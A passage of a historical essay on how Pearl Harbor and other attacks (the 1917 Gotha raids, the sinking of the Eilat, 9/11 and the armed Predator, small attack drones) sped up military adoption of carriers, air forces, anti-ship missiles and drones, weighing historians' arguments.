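| *Pennsylvania*, *Maryland*, *Tennessee* | Damaged | By the end of March 1942 |

Six of the eight fought again, because the harbour was shallow enough for salvage crews to raise ships from the bottom.

None of the Pacific Fleet's three carriers was at Pearl Harbor during the attack. The *Enterprise* was returning from Wake Island after delivering fighters, the *Lexington* was taking aircraft to Midway, and the *Saratoga* was at San Diego. The Japanese did not attack the oil tanks, the submarine base or most of the navy yard. In May 1942 the yard patched up the damaged carrier *Yorktown* in three days, in time for the Battle of Midway.

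The losses are weak evidence of how battleships would do against aircraft at sea, because the ships were moored and not ready for action. Naval Gazing points out that any carriers in port would have suffered the same fate.

### The *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*

Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank the new British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the older battlecruiser *Repulse* while both were under way and firing back. The ships had sailed from Singapore to attack Japanese landings in Malaya. They had no fighters to protect them, and their officers believed the ships were out of range of Japanese bombers.

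On 10 December, 85 Japanese bombers from land bases in Indochina found the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*. An early torpedo hit on the *Prince of Wales* bent a propeller shaft, flooded her engine rooms and knocked out much of her electrical power. The *Repulse* dodged several attacks before a torpedo struck her, and she could still make 25 knots. Three more torpedoes sank her, and the *Prince of Wales* went down about an hour later. About 840 men died. By Naval Gazing's count, the Japanese dropped 49 torpedoes and 8 hit.

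Aircraft had never before sunk a capital ship in these conditions without help from other ships. Naval Gazing considers both ships unusually vulnerable, because the *Repulse* was a lightly modernised First World War ship and the *Prince of Wales* had serious design flaws. Even so, after 10 December an admiral could hardly send battleships within reach of enemy bombers without fighters overhead. The attackers had flown from land, so it was still unclear whether carriers could do a battleship's job.

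### Carriers by default

With the battle fleet out of action, the carrier became the US Navy's main offensive weapon "by default", as Jones puts it. The Pacific Fleet began its first offensive on 1 February 1942, eight weeks after the attack, with raids on the Marshall and Gilbert Islands, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Kimmel had already planned to threaten the Marshalls to draw the Japanese fleet into battle, according to Trent Hone's *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific* (2009). But the raiding carriers had no line of battleships to support them.

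The lack of battleships does not fully explain the Navy's reliance on carriers, because even an undamaged battle fleet would have been slow and hard to fuel. By June 1942 the Navy had seven old battleships at San Francisco, including the three least damaged at Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet at the end of December, left them there during the Battle of Midway. They could make only about 21 knots, while the carriers could exceed 30, and they burned more oil than the fleet's few tankers could easily supply.

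### What the government had already decided

The eleven *Essex*-class carriers on order in December 1941 were not a result of the attack. The Naval Review, a British journal, dates the design and authorization of the class to the late 1930s.

The Army had also reorganised its aviation by then. On 20 June 1941 it created the Army Air Forces, which put the Air Corps and the combat air units under a single headquarters led by General Arnold. That August, Arnold's planners worked out what it would take to defeat Germany and Japan from the air. They asked for more than 60,000 aircraft and over two million men, and they made strategic bombing of Germany the main effort.

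The Navy had begun using radar to direct fighters too. It installed a set on the *Yorktown* in 1940, and Halsey ran trials in early 1941. He first let the senior pilot in the air direct the other fighters. The British had found that an officer on the ship did this better, and Halsey's results improved when he adopted their method, according to Will Edwards's 2016 article in the International Journal of Naval History.

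### What the attack sped up

On 6 January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. He noted that the 1942 target was only 10,000 above the goal he had set in the spring of 1940. American factories missed both targets, but they delivered about 47,800 military aircraft in 1942 and about 85,900 in 1943, the latter more than four times the 1941 total. In the same speech Roosevelt asked for 45,000 tanks in 1942 and 75,000 in 1943, so the push for more production was not limited to aircraft.

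On 9 March 1942 the Army divided its forces at home into three equal commands, for air, ground and supply. Arnold had proposed a similar division in November 1941, and Marshall had liked the idea. After the attack Congress gave the President power to rearrange government departments for the duration of the war, so Roosevelt could approve the plan without a separate law. The airmen now had equal standing with the ground forces, but they remained part of the Army.

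The attack also shortened the wait for new carriers. In August 1941 Roosevelt noted that the Navy expected no new fleet carrier before 1944, but seven *Essex*-class carriers were in service by the end of 1943.

In August 1941, Roosevelt suggested turning some of the cruisers under construction into small carriers. The General Board advised against it in October because it thought such ships would involve too many compromises. Roosevelt asked for another study, and in January 1942 the Navy ordered the first conversion. Nine of these light carriers were in service by the end of 1943.

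This comes closer to the usual story than anything that happened to Billy Mitchell, in that senior officers turned down a usable weapon and the Navy ordered it within weeks of an enemy attack. But the Board's refusal lasted only about three months, and Roosevelt was already pressing it to reconsider. The Board was also rejecting an inferior kind of carrier when eleven first-rate ones were already on order.

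Naval aviators also gained influence faster. When the war began, only two of the Navy's admirals had spent their careers in aviation, by Edwards's count. In January 1942 Rear Admiral John Towers, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, persuaded a reluctant House Appropriations Committee to raise the limit on aviator admirals from nine to thirty-one by 1943.

### What the attack made possible

In August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in the Army beyond their first year. On 8 December it voted 388 to 1 for war with Japan, and the Senate voted 82 to 0. Within a week Congress let the Army send drafted men anywhere in the world, which the draft law of 1940 had forbidden.

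The fall of France had persuaded Congress to pay for a huge air force and navy, but not to halt civilian car production or send conscripts overseas. Pearl Harbor ended the resistance to both almost overnight. In February 1942 the government stopped the industry from making civilian cars, of which it had built more than three million in 1941, and the factories turned to tanks, aircraft engines and bombers. It probably mattered little that the attack came from the air, since the public would have been just as angry if Japanese battleships had shelled the fleet.

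The change in the Navy's shipbuilding had more to do with aircraft, because carriers were now gaining at the expense of battleships. In the expansion law of July 1940, battleships made up 29 per cent of the tonnage and carriers 15 per cent. In July 1942 Congress authorized another 1.9 million tons of warships, of which 500,000 tons, or 26 per cent, were carriers and none were battleships. The Navy had already suspended work on five very large battleships, the *Montana* class, and it cancelled them in 1943.

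However, Congress passed the 1942 law about a month after Midway. By then American carriers had fought two major battles, and their performance may have persuaded Congress more than the losses at Pearl Harbor had.

### Why carriers could not simply replace battleships

Thomas Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, argues that the Navy's doctrine in December 1941 did not allow "a straightforward substitution of carriers" for the damaged battle fleet. He calls it a myth that the Navy simply switched to carriers after losing its battleships.

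Trent Hone's account of the Navy's manuals shows that the Navy had prepared much better for a battleship action. From 1930 the fleet had standard battle plans with short codes, so an admiral could start an elaborate manoeuvre with a very short signal. In plan 1L, the "1" meant that the American battleships would steam in the same direction as the enemy's, and the "L" meant that they would fight at long range, between 21,000 and 27,000 yards. In plan 2M they would steam in the opposite direction and fight at 17,000 to 21,000 yards. Cruisers and destroyers had set places at each end of the line, and the carriers waited on the side away from the enemy.

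The Navy had worked out less thoroughly how several carriers should fight together. For much of the interwar period it had only two large carriers, and in the Fleet Problems it usually put them on opposite sides. Keeping carriers apart also made sense before radar, when a carrier's best protection was to stay hidden and an enemy that found two together could put both out of action.

Trent Hone nevertheless disagrees with historians who think the carriers made the Navy's prewar tactical ideas useless. Officers still wanted to concentrate their strength and attack with every type of ship and aircraft at once, and Nimitz's plans for 1944 still aimed to bring the Japanese fleet to battle. This is compatible with Thomas Hone's argument, because the Navy's officers knew what they wanted a fleet to do but had yet to learn how a group of carriers could do it.

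### From the Coral Sea to Santa Cruz

The Battle of the Coral Sea, on 7 and 8 May 1942, was the first in which two fleets fought without coming within sight of each other. American aircraft sank a Japanese light carrier, and the Japanese called off their invasion of Port Moresby in New Guinea. The Americans lost the carrier *Lexington*, which exploded hours after a Japanese air attack when petrol vapour from its damaged fuel system caught fire.

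The *Yorktown*'s airmen noticed that the Japanese escorts had scattered under attack and left their carriers short of anti-aircraft cover. The US Navy drew up firing zones for each type of anti-aircraft gun and increased each carrier's fighters to 27. The *Yorktown*'s crew also started draining the ship's fuel lines before an attack and filling them with carbon dioxide.

At Midway, on 4 June, American dive bombers sank four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost the *Yorktown*. It was a great victory, but Jones points to poor coordination between squadrons and too little fighter protection. The slow torpedo bombers attacked mostly without escorts. Most were lost, and none scored a hit.

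After Pearl Harbor, the Navy at first moved further from the methods it would use in 1944. According to Edwards, Admiral King ordered carriers not to operate in groups until more escorts were available. In September the Navy appointed Towers to command the Pacific Fleet's air forces, a post that let him develop tactics but gave him no authority over carriers in battle.

The campaign for Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, exposed more serious faults. American carriers operated alone or in loose pairs at the battles of the Eastern Solomons, in August, and Santa Cruz, in October. Their launch schedules clashed, their crews improvised communications, and the officers directing the fighters often could not get them into position in time. A Japanese submarine sank the *Wasp* in September, and at Santa Cruz the Japanese sank the *Hornet* and badly damaged the *Enterprise*.

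Edwards blames much of the Santa Cruz defeat on Rear Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, who was not an aviator and launched his aircraft too late for the fighters to gain height. Osborne Hardison, the captain of the *Enterprise*, reported instead that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine", because attacks from several directions had overwhelmed even well-trained teams. Hardison's explanation seems better, since fighter direction had also gone wrong in August under another admiral.

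### PAC-10

King's staff analysed these battles in two secret bulletins, but did not issue them until March 1943. Individual commanders did much of the useful work. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman wanted to put several carriers in one tight formation, with a common timetable for launching and landing. Rear Admiral DeWitt Ramsey preferred single carriers, which he thought more flexible in attack. Early in 1943 the two men took turns commanding the Pacific's two available carriers in exercises, but did not settle their disagreement.

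Sherman and Ramsey were both committed aviators, yet they disagreed about whether carriers should fight together, so removing the battleship officers would not have settled the question. That is awkward for Edwards's main thesis, which is that the delay in using carriers properly came from a shortage of ships, immature technology and the resistance of battleship officers, and that the Navy did not need to learn much from battle.

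New equipment helped to settle the question in Sherman's favour. New radios gave ships and aircraft four separate channels. Radar screens showed a map of the surrounding aircraft, and transponders identified the friendly ones. Each ship collected this information in one room, the combat information centre. Anti-aircraft shells no longer needed a direct hit, because a tiny radio device called a proximity fuse set them off when they came near an aircraft. Carriers in a group could now detect an approaching attack and pool their fighters and guns against it.

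Before the war, each squadron commander in the Pacific Fleet's surface forces wrote his own instructions for small battles. This worked as long as the same ships trained together, but in November 1942 commanders off Guadalcanal had to fight with ships that had joined them at the last moment, and they suffered severe losses. The fleet then sent out so many bulletins and letters of advice that they began to contradict one another.

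In April 1943 Nimitz asked a board to revise the fleet's cruising instructions. Its members were three surface officers and one aviator, Captain Apollo Soucek, who had been second-in-command of the *Hornet* when it sank. The board went well beyond its orders and wrote a new manual, PAC-10, which the fleet issued in June. PAC-10 gave every ship in the Pacific the same tactics, so that ships could meet at sea and fight together "without exchanging a mass of special instructions". It also applied the old system of coded battle plans to small forces.

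Carriers under attack were to stay together inside a screen of escorts. According to Edwards, PAC-10 left the rules for attacking with carriers to Towers and his staff.

The common manual mattered more as the fleet grew. Most of the ships that went into the central Pacific in November 1943 were new, most of their officers were reservists, and many of their sailors had never been to sea.

### Task Force 58

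Vice Admiral Raymond Spruance, who commanded the November offensive against the Gilbert Islands, kept his carrier groups in fixed areas near the landings. The aviators complained that this wasted the carriers' mobility and made them an easy target for the Japanese. Japanese torpedo aircraft, which often attacked at dusk or at night, damaged the light carrier *Independence*.

Edwards sees this as a battleship admiral misusing carriers, but Trent Hone shows that Spruance was worried about a real danger. His two main landings were more than a hundred miles apart, and American intelligence thought the Japanese could send ten battleships and seven carriers against either. If the Japanese fleet came, he planned to gather twelve battleships into a single line. It stayed away because it had sent its carrier aircraft south to defend Rabaul.

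In January 1944 Rear Admiral Marc Mitscher, a career aviator, took over the fast carriers, now called Task Force 58. In the Marshalls he moved his carrier groups between supporting the landings and attacking Japanese airfields, instead of tying each group to one island. By February, when they attacked the base at Truk, his carriers were sending a steady flow of aircraft over the target instead of the separate large raids they had used before. Under the full routine in Mitscher's instructions of May 1944, fighters would clear the air at dawn, and bombers would follow in successive waves while other fighters protected the ships.

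Task Force 58 had fifteen carriers and about 900 aircraft when it met the Japanese fleet in the Battle of the Philippine Sea that June. Its fighters shot down hundreds of attackers on the first day. Aviators again complained that Spruance had kept the carriers too close to a landing, this time on Saipan, and so let most of the Japanese carriers escape. King ordered that any task force commander who was not an aviator must have an aviator as his chief of staff.

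The Navy had taken two and a half years, and lost four fleet carriers, to get from Pearl Harbor to this force.

### Did battleships stay central?

James FitzSimonds, a retired Navy captain who teaches at the Naval War College, thinks historians have greatly exaggerated the carrier's advantage over the battleship. Robert Farley summarises and disputes his case in *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater of the Second World War* (The Diplomat, 2020).

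FitzSimonds argues that carrier aircraft could not reliably sink battleships at sea or in a well-guarded harbour. Carrier aircraft alone sank very few battleships, all in 1944 and 1945, when the Americans had enormous advantages. He concludes that battleships remained central to naval power in the Pacific and admirals on both sides could have used them more boldly.

Naval Gazing's figures support him on the sinkings. It counts fourteen battleships and battlecruisers that sank at sea in the war. Aircraft sank five, other capital ships four, smaller surface ships three and submarines two. Only two of the five that fell to aircraft were victims of carriers:

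| Ship | Date | Attacking force | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* | December 1941 | 85 land-based bombers | 8 torpedoes |
| *Roma* | September 1943 | 6 land-based bombers | 2 guided bombs |
| *Musashi* | October 1944 | 259 carrier sorties against her whole fleet | 19 torpedoes, 17 bombs |
| *Yamato* | April 1945 | 386 carrier aircraft against her and nine escorts | 13 torpedoes, at least 8 bombs |

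While the Americans concentrated on the *Musashi*, the rest of its fleet got through. The next day four Japanese battleships surprised a group of small escort carriers off the island of Samar and sank one.

Farley agrees that carrier aircraft probably could not have sunk the *Yamato* or the *Musashi* in 1942 or 1943, and that the Navy made too little use of the battleships that survived Pearl Harbor. But he thinks FitzSimonds goes too far. Aircraft could damage a battleship badly enough for ships or submarines to finish it, while battleships had almost no chance of sinking carriers, which they could not find or reach at a distance. He also asks why navies stopped building battleships if they were still so important. The United States had 25 at the end of the war and only four by the early 1960s.

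This last argument is weaker than the others, since a weapon can be valuable in one war and a poor purchase for the next. The two carriers that battleships sank during the war, the British *Glorious* in 1940 and the American escort carrier off Samar, were also unusual cases. Farley's argument about range is stronger, because a carrier could threaten ships 200 miles away, compared with about 20 miles for a battleship.

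According to the forum summary *Aircraft Carriers Versus Battleships in War and Myth with James R. FitzSimonds*, FitzSimonds also said in a talk that the Navy understood during the war that battleships mattered more than carriers, and that the "carrier revolution" is a postwar idea. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in December 1942 contradicts him. It said that the battleship's role of winning sea battles had "practically vanished", and that victory would go to the navy that thought in terms of Midway and the carrier.

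But Spruance's battle plans show that some senior officers still counted on battleships. For the attack on Truk, he put all his fast battleships in one carrier group in case the Japanese fleet came out to fight. Modern battleships also gave the carriers a great deal of protection. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1946), each had about twenty 5-inch guns, mainly for anti-aircraft fire, and some 125 smaller anti-aircraft barrels.

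Rountree (2023), in *The Final Countdown*, credits the Navy's success to battleships and carriers working together. Defence in Depth's *The role of the capital ship in naval strategy* (2016) says the same of the fight against Germany's surface fleet. That seems a fair description of 1944, when carriers did most of the attacking and battleships guarded them against aircraft and the occasional enemy ship that got too close.

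### American air power in 1943 without Pearl Harbor

The effect of the attack depends on what Japan would have done instead. If Japan had attacked the Philippines and Malaya in December 1941 but left Hawaii alone, the United States would very probably still have gone to war, because the Philippines were American territory with American troops on them. Factories would have switched to war production and the *Essex*-class carriers would have arrived at much the same times. The Army's air force in 1943 would have looked almost identical.

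Without the attack, the Pacific Fleet would have kept its eight battleships, and Kimmel might have taken them towards the Marshalls to look for a battle. The battleships would have been slow and short of tankers, with three carriers in support against Japan's six. Any battleship sunk there would have gone down in deep water, beyond salvage, and probably with far more of its crew than at Pearl Harbor. The Navy could have reached the same conclusion about carriers through a worse defeat, or it could have waited for its new ships and lost little.

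If Japan had attacked no American territory and the United States had still been officially at peace in 1943, the Navy would have had the seven fleet carriers of 1941 and perhaps none of the *Essex* class, which it did not expect until 1944. It might have had no light carriers either, although Roosevelt was pushing for them. Aircraft production would have kept rising towards the goal of 50,000 a year, with many going to Britain and the Soviet Union. Before Pearl Harbor, the Army had planned for 84 combat groups, and it might have had most of them by 1943. That would still have been one of the largest air forces in the world, but perhaps half the size of the real one.

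The United States would almost certainly have become a major air power by the mid-1940s without the attack, because it had already ordered the carriers and many of the aircraft. The size of the force in 1943 is much harder to judge, because it depends on whether some other event would have brought the country into the war. A German submarine had sunk an American destroyer in October 1941 without Congress declaring war.

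The hardest part to guess is how the Navy would have used its carriers. A book quoted in Isegoria's *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II took almost everyone* (2026) suggests that radar may have mattered most. Aircraft might have lost most of their value against ships if radar had been much better at aiming heavy anti-aircraft guns, and carriers might have been too vulnerable to use if radar had been much worse at giving warning and directing fighters. The Navy was already testing radar before the attack, and with more carriers it could have practised using several together in peacetime. But its umpires had struggled to judge carrier raids in 1932, and an exercise might not have revealed the faults that Japanese pilots exposed at Santa Cruz.

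## Which other attacks made a military adopt a technology?

Pearl Harbor sped up changes that the United States had mostly begun to pay for. Four other episodes look like better examples of an attack forcing a military to change: the German air raids on London in 1917, the sinking of an Israeli destroyer in 1967, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the drone strikes of the 2020s. These cases were chosen because the military changed afterwards, so they can show how an attack affects a government but not how often it has that effect.

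### The Gotha raids and the Royal Air Force

On the morning of 13 June 1917, twenty Gothas, large German bombers, took off from airfields at Ghent in Belgium. Fourteen flew on to London together, and 72 bombs fell within a mile of Liverpool Street Station. Another bomb went through three floors of a school in Poplar and exploded in a classroom of 64 infants, killing 18 children. In all, the raid killed 162 people and injured 426, according to *The Few and the First Battle of Britain* (Haines, 2020). British pilots made 94 flights against the Gothas, but only 11 got close enough to attack, and every bomber returned to base.

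Twenty-two Gothas set out again on 7 July, and the raid killed 54 people and injured 190. The British sent up 79 aircraft, which struggled with jammed guns and lack of speed. Mobs in London then attacked shops with German-sounding names. *The Birth of the Royal Air Force* (2018), on the British government's history blog, describes a raid in which 95 pilots in 21 types of aircraft shot down one bomber and lost two of their own. It calls this the first raid, but the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1917* records no German losses on 13 June.

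Britain was already using military aircraft. The Army had the Royal Flying Corps and the Navy had the Royal Naval Air Service, and both had been at war for three years. London was short of fighters because Field Marshal Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, wanted the squadrons for his offensives. It also lacked anti-aircraft guns because there were too few guns and men to go round. There were no public air-raid warnings because ministers feared that people would panic or come out to watch. On 28 June, the Home Secretary told Parliament that he could not post a constable at each of London's 2,400 schools to give the alarm, and that he had no reason to think the schools needed one.

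The Army and Navy had, however, spent years resisting a common air authority. Major Baird, the junior minister who introduced the Air Force Bill that November, went through the history in Hansard's *Air Force Bill*:

- In 1912 Britain formed a single flying corps with a naval wing and a military wing, and a joint committee to coordinate them. The committee's members tended to divide into a naval party and a military party.
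- The naval wing became a separate service in 1914, and the committee stopped meeting.
- Lord Derby chaired a new committee to settle the two services' competing claims. It had too little power, and he resigned.
- An Air Board under Lord Curzon followed in May 1916, and a stronger one that December.

Baird spoke politely of the latest board, whose members all worked together in the Hotel Cecil. But *The Birth of the Royal Air Force* says that the Admiralty, and to a lesser extent the War Office, tended to obstruct anything that limited their freedom.

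Four days after the July raid, Prime Minister David Lloyd George set up a committee on air defence and the organisation of the air services. He was its chairman in name, but in practice its only member was Jan Smuts, a South African general who sat in the British War Cabinet. Smuts reported on London's defences within eight days. On 31 July the government put the capital's guns, fighter squadrons and observation posts under one commander, in the London Air Defence Area. It also approved air-raid warnings.

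Smuts's second report, of 17 August, called for an air ministry and a single air service. The War Cabinet approved it in principle a week later. The Air Force (Constitution) Act received royal assent on 29 November, and the Royal Air Force was formed on 1 April 1918. By the end of the war it had about 300,000 people and more than 22,000 aircraft, according to *Formation of the Royal Air Force* (Wells, 2016).

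London's defences already had a single commander eight months before the RAF existed, so the new service was not the main remedy for the raids. Smuts's argument for an independent air force, which Air Force Magazine reprinted in 2009 as *Airpower's Magna Carta*, was largely about attacking Germany. He thought air attacks on industry and cities might become "the principal operations of war", with armies and navies in a secondary role. The raids on London were his evidence that aircraft could fight independently. He also thought neither the existing services nor the Air Board could manage the huge number of aircraft Britain planned to build.

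Baird's case to Parliament was more administrative. The Air Board supplied training aircraft, while the Army supplied the pilots and airfields, so a shortage of any one of these could waste the others. Colonel Gretton, a Conservative MP, objected that the Bill would create "a third command" beside the Army and Navy, and wanted to forbid the new Air Council from ordering its own operations. *Formation of The Royal Air Force* records that the Speaker refused to put this to a vote because it contradicted the whole purpose of the Bill. The House voted that day to call the new body a "Force" rather than a "Service", by 90 votes to none.

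It is unclear whether Britain would have created the RAF without the raids, since the idea was not new. When the government set up the first Air Board in May 1916, one minister told the Commons that an air ministry might grow out of it. Smuts himself wanted an air ministry before he began his inquiry. But he wrote in his report that people had generally expected the idea "to be kept in view but not realized during this war". German airships had also bombed Britain in 1915 and 1916, and those raids had not led to a law creating an air force.

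The bombing raids of 1917 therefore probably turned a plan for after the war into a wartime law. This may have made a large difference, because the Admiralty and the War Office might have held off an independent air force in peacetime. The American services, with no enemy bombing Washington, did so until 1947. In 1917, according to RAF100 Schools' *The Creation of the Royal Air Force*, urgent problems at home and at the front overrode the doubts of Haig and other senior officers.

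The speed of the decision also caused problems. An RAF Museum article on the Smuts report argues that the reform was in some ways a step backwards. Smuts consulted only one military man, Sir David Henderson, the head of military aeronautics, and did not ask why the Army and Navy needed their own air arms. The article argues that their needs were too specialised for a joint force to meet. The weakness of British carrier aviation in 1939 supports this criticism. The raids forced Parliament to act, but they did not show how to organise a fleet's aircraft.

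### The sinking of the *Eilat*

On 21 October 1967, four months after the Six-Day War, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, which was patrolling about thirteen miles off Port Said, Egypt. It was the first time that missiles fired from one vessel had sunk another. The boats fired Soviet-made Styx missiles, which used their own radar to home in on a ship. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, counts four missiles, while the U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976) counts three. Forty-seven of the crew died.

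The *Eilat*'s captain, Commander Itzhak Shoshan, was worried about submarines. He saw two small boats on radar but ignored them because they looked the same as the torpedo boats he had sunk earlier that year. The type that attacked him, the Komar class, was small and cheap, but each boat carried two missiles, either of which could cripple a destroyer from beyond the range of its guns.

The Israeli navy already knew about such weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* credits Israel with developing the West's first missile boats in the 1960s, along with its own missile, the Gabriel. Israeli naval scientists then learned about the Styx, which had twice the Gabriel's range, and began working on ways to counter it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Israeli navy understood by 1966 that it faced a different kind of threat.

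According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first of twelve French-built boats for the Gabriel missile arrived about two years after the *Eilat* was sunk. All twelve, along with two larger boats built in Israel, were in service when the next war began in October 1973. CIMSEC's *Orit* says that the navy changed its doctrine after the 1967 war and replaced its big gun-armed ships with small, fast missile boats. The loss of the *Eilat* was one reason for that decision, but the boats and the missile were already under development. If the navy had started from nothing in October 1967, it would have struggled to have them ready by 1973.

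The US Navy had been slower. Under its doctrine, surface ships did not need long-range anti-ship missiles as long as carriers could provide aircraft, and many in Congress agreed. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, describes a service divided into three "unions", for carriers, submarines and surface ships. The carrier union had the most influence and did not want to pay for a weapon that might compete with aircraft. The carrier admirals of the 1960s were defending an established weapon against a newer one, as the battleship admirals had done forty years earlier.

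They had a reasonable case, because a carrier's aircraft could reach much further than a missile and could find and identify the target first. But a destroyer sailing without a carrier had only its guns and some anti-aircraft missiles that the Navy had adapted for use against ships after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

After the *Eilat* sank, Secretary of the Navy Paul Nitze ordered a study of cruise missiles and assigned it, through the Chief of Naval Operations, to Rear Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who was already worried about the growth of the Soviet navy. The study led to the Harpoon, which became the Navy's standard anti-ship missile.

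| Date | The Harpoon |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The Navy begins work on a missile to hit submarines on the surface. |
| October 1967 | The *Eilat* sinks, and surface ships become the missile's main target. |
| 1968 | The formal development project begins. |
| November 1970 | A Pentagon review board approves development. |
| June 1971 | McDonnell Douglas wins the main contract. |
| October 1972 | The first test missile flies. |
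| 1977 | The Navy has the missile in service. |

CSIS, an American research institute, gives the starting date and explains that the Harpoon got its name because "whale" was naval slang for a submarine. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, a reference page on American missiles, gives the dates for the project, contract and first flight.

So the sinking changed the purpose of an existing missile and made it much more important. But the Harpoon did not enter service with the fleet until almost ten years after the attack, and opposition to it continued. According to Engel, the carrier admirals supported it only after the Navy had limited its range so that it would not threaten the role of their aircraft.

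Defences against missiles followed a similar course. NavWeaps says the sinking caused "a major panic among the world's navies", which had designed their air defences to shoot down piloted aircraft. But it also says the US Navy first tested a short-range defence against such missiles, a launcher for eight Sea Sparrows, in February 1967, eight months before the attack. Naval Gazing's *Sea Sparrow* (2022) rejects the idea that anti-missile systems began with the *Eilat*, and describes an earlier American plan to adapt an army missile called the Mauler. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), a multinational programme to improve the Sea Sparrow began in about 1970.

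Navies adopted the cheaper responses first. They soon fitted most of their warships with radar jammers and with chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, and they changed their tactics. Naval Gazing points out that the *Eilat* had been an easy target, over twenty years old, with weak anti-aircraft guns and no electronic defences. An automatic gun took much longer. The Phalanx finds and fires at incoming missiles without a human gunner. The US Navy put a prototype on a ship in 1973, and the first production models entered service in 1980.

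Buying the gun did not guarantee that it would be used. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby. Like the radar on Oahu in 1941, it worked, but the people in charge were not ready to use it.

The sinking of the *Eilat* is probably the clearest case of an attack proving that a weapon worked. Navies could no longer treat a missile boat as a slightly more dangerous torpedo boat. But Israel, the United States and the Soviet Union were already working on anti-ship missiles, and the Soviet Union was already selling them. If Egypt had not sunk the *Eilat*, within a few years some other small navy would very likely have shown that the missiles worked.

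### The armed Predator

The Predator was a slow, unmanned aircraft that American forces had used for reconnaissance over the Balkans in the 1990s. Its pilot sat on the ground and watched through its cameras. On 7 September 2000 the CIA began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Twice that autumn the cameras showed a tall man in white robes who analysts thought was probably bin Laden. The United States had no weapon nearby that could hit him before he moved.

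Putting a missile on the Predator, the drone that had found Osama bin Laden, was an obvious answer, and the Air Force was already working on it. In February 2001, seven months before the attacks of 11 September, a Predator successfully fired Hellfire missiles at a tank on a test range in Nevada. The attacks therefore cannot explain the invention of the armed drone.

According to the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, some of the delay over the next seven months was technical. Engineers had designed the Hellfire to destroy tanks, and its warhead needed changes before it would reliably kill people in a building. The version the Air Force planned in mid-2001 would not have been able to hit a moving vehicle.

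The rest of the delay was about money and responsibility, with the CIA and the Defense Department disagreeing over who would pay for the aircraft. On 11 July Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told both to have Predators that could carry missiles ready by 1 September. He also told them to agree on how to share the costs by 1 August, but they did not. The CIA's deputy director questioned whether it made sense to spend the money before anyone had decided to fly the armed version.

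On 1 August a committee of deputies concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with a Predator as an act of self-defence. It left open who would pay, who would authorize a strike and who would fire. When their superiors discussed the matter on 4 September, George Tenet, the CIA's director, doubted that he should be operating such a weapon outside the military chain of command. Two of his senior officials had said they would happily pull the trigger, and he told them that neither they nor he had the authority. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said they might use the armed Predator in the spring of 2002.

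A week later al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. President George W. Bush gave the CIA broad powers to attack the organisation. On 7 October, the first night of the American air campaign, armed Predators flew over Afghanistan and one of them fired a missile.

The attacks brought the weapon's first use forward by about six months, judging by the date Rice had mentioned. They may have done more, since officials who could not decide in September who would fire it might not have decided by the spring. Tenet's questions were sensible. He was asking whether an intelligence agency should kill people by remote control, and the American government answered him in a few days, when hardly anyone wanted to argue for restraint. Over the next decade armed drones became a routine weapon of both the CIA and the Air Force.

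The armed Predator had the shortest gap between attack and use of the historical cases, at 26 days, because the aircraft and missile already existed. Much of the resistance that the September 11 attacks removed was reluctance to take responsibility for them. The hijackers used airliners, so the attacks created a need for the drone without demonstrating anything about it.

### Small attack drones

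The most recent case is about much smaller and cheaper machines. A one-way attack drone carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. The smallest are the first-person-view (FPV) drones common in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through a camera and which can cost less than $1,000. They have spread through a series of foreign wars and attacks, and the American response has been gradual:

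| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The Pentagon gives the Army charge of a joint office for defence against small drones. |
| September–November 2020 | Azerbaijan defeats Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, with heavy use of Turkish and Israeli drones. |
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine. |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. |
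| 28 January 2024 | A drone kills three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. |
| September 2024 | The Pentagon gives Replicator a second task, the defence of bases against small drones. |
| 30 April 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the Army to put drones in every division by the end of 2026. |
| 1 June 2025 | In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacks Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from trucks. |
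| 10 July 2025 | Hegseth issues his memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. |
| 2026 | The United States and Israel fight a war with Iran. |

The US military had been using drones for years, so it's hard to say it refused them. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, said the Army had more unmanned systems than anyone else in the world. But he did not want many more, because they would take money from aircraft with pilots. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes him to show how an institution noticed a new weapon but kept it in a minor role.

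Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters in 2006. Its commander said that this raised the success rate of missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Starting in 2014, the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, mainly to provide extra surveillance for helicopter pilots. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to pairing drones with helicopters.

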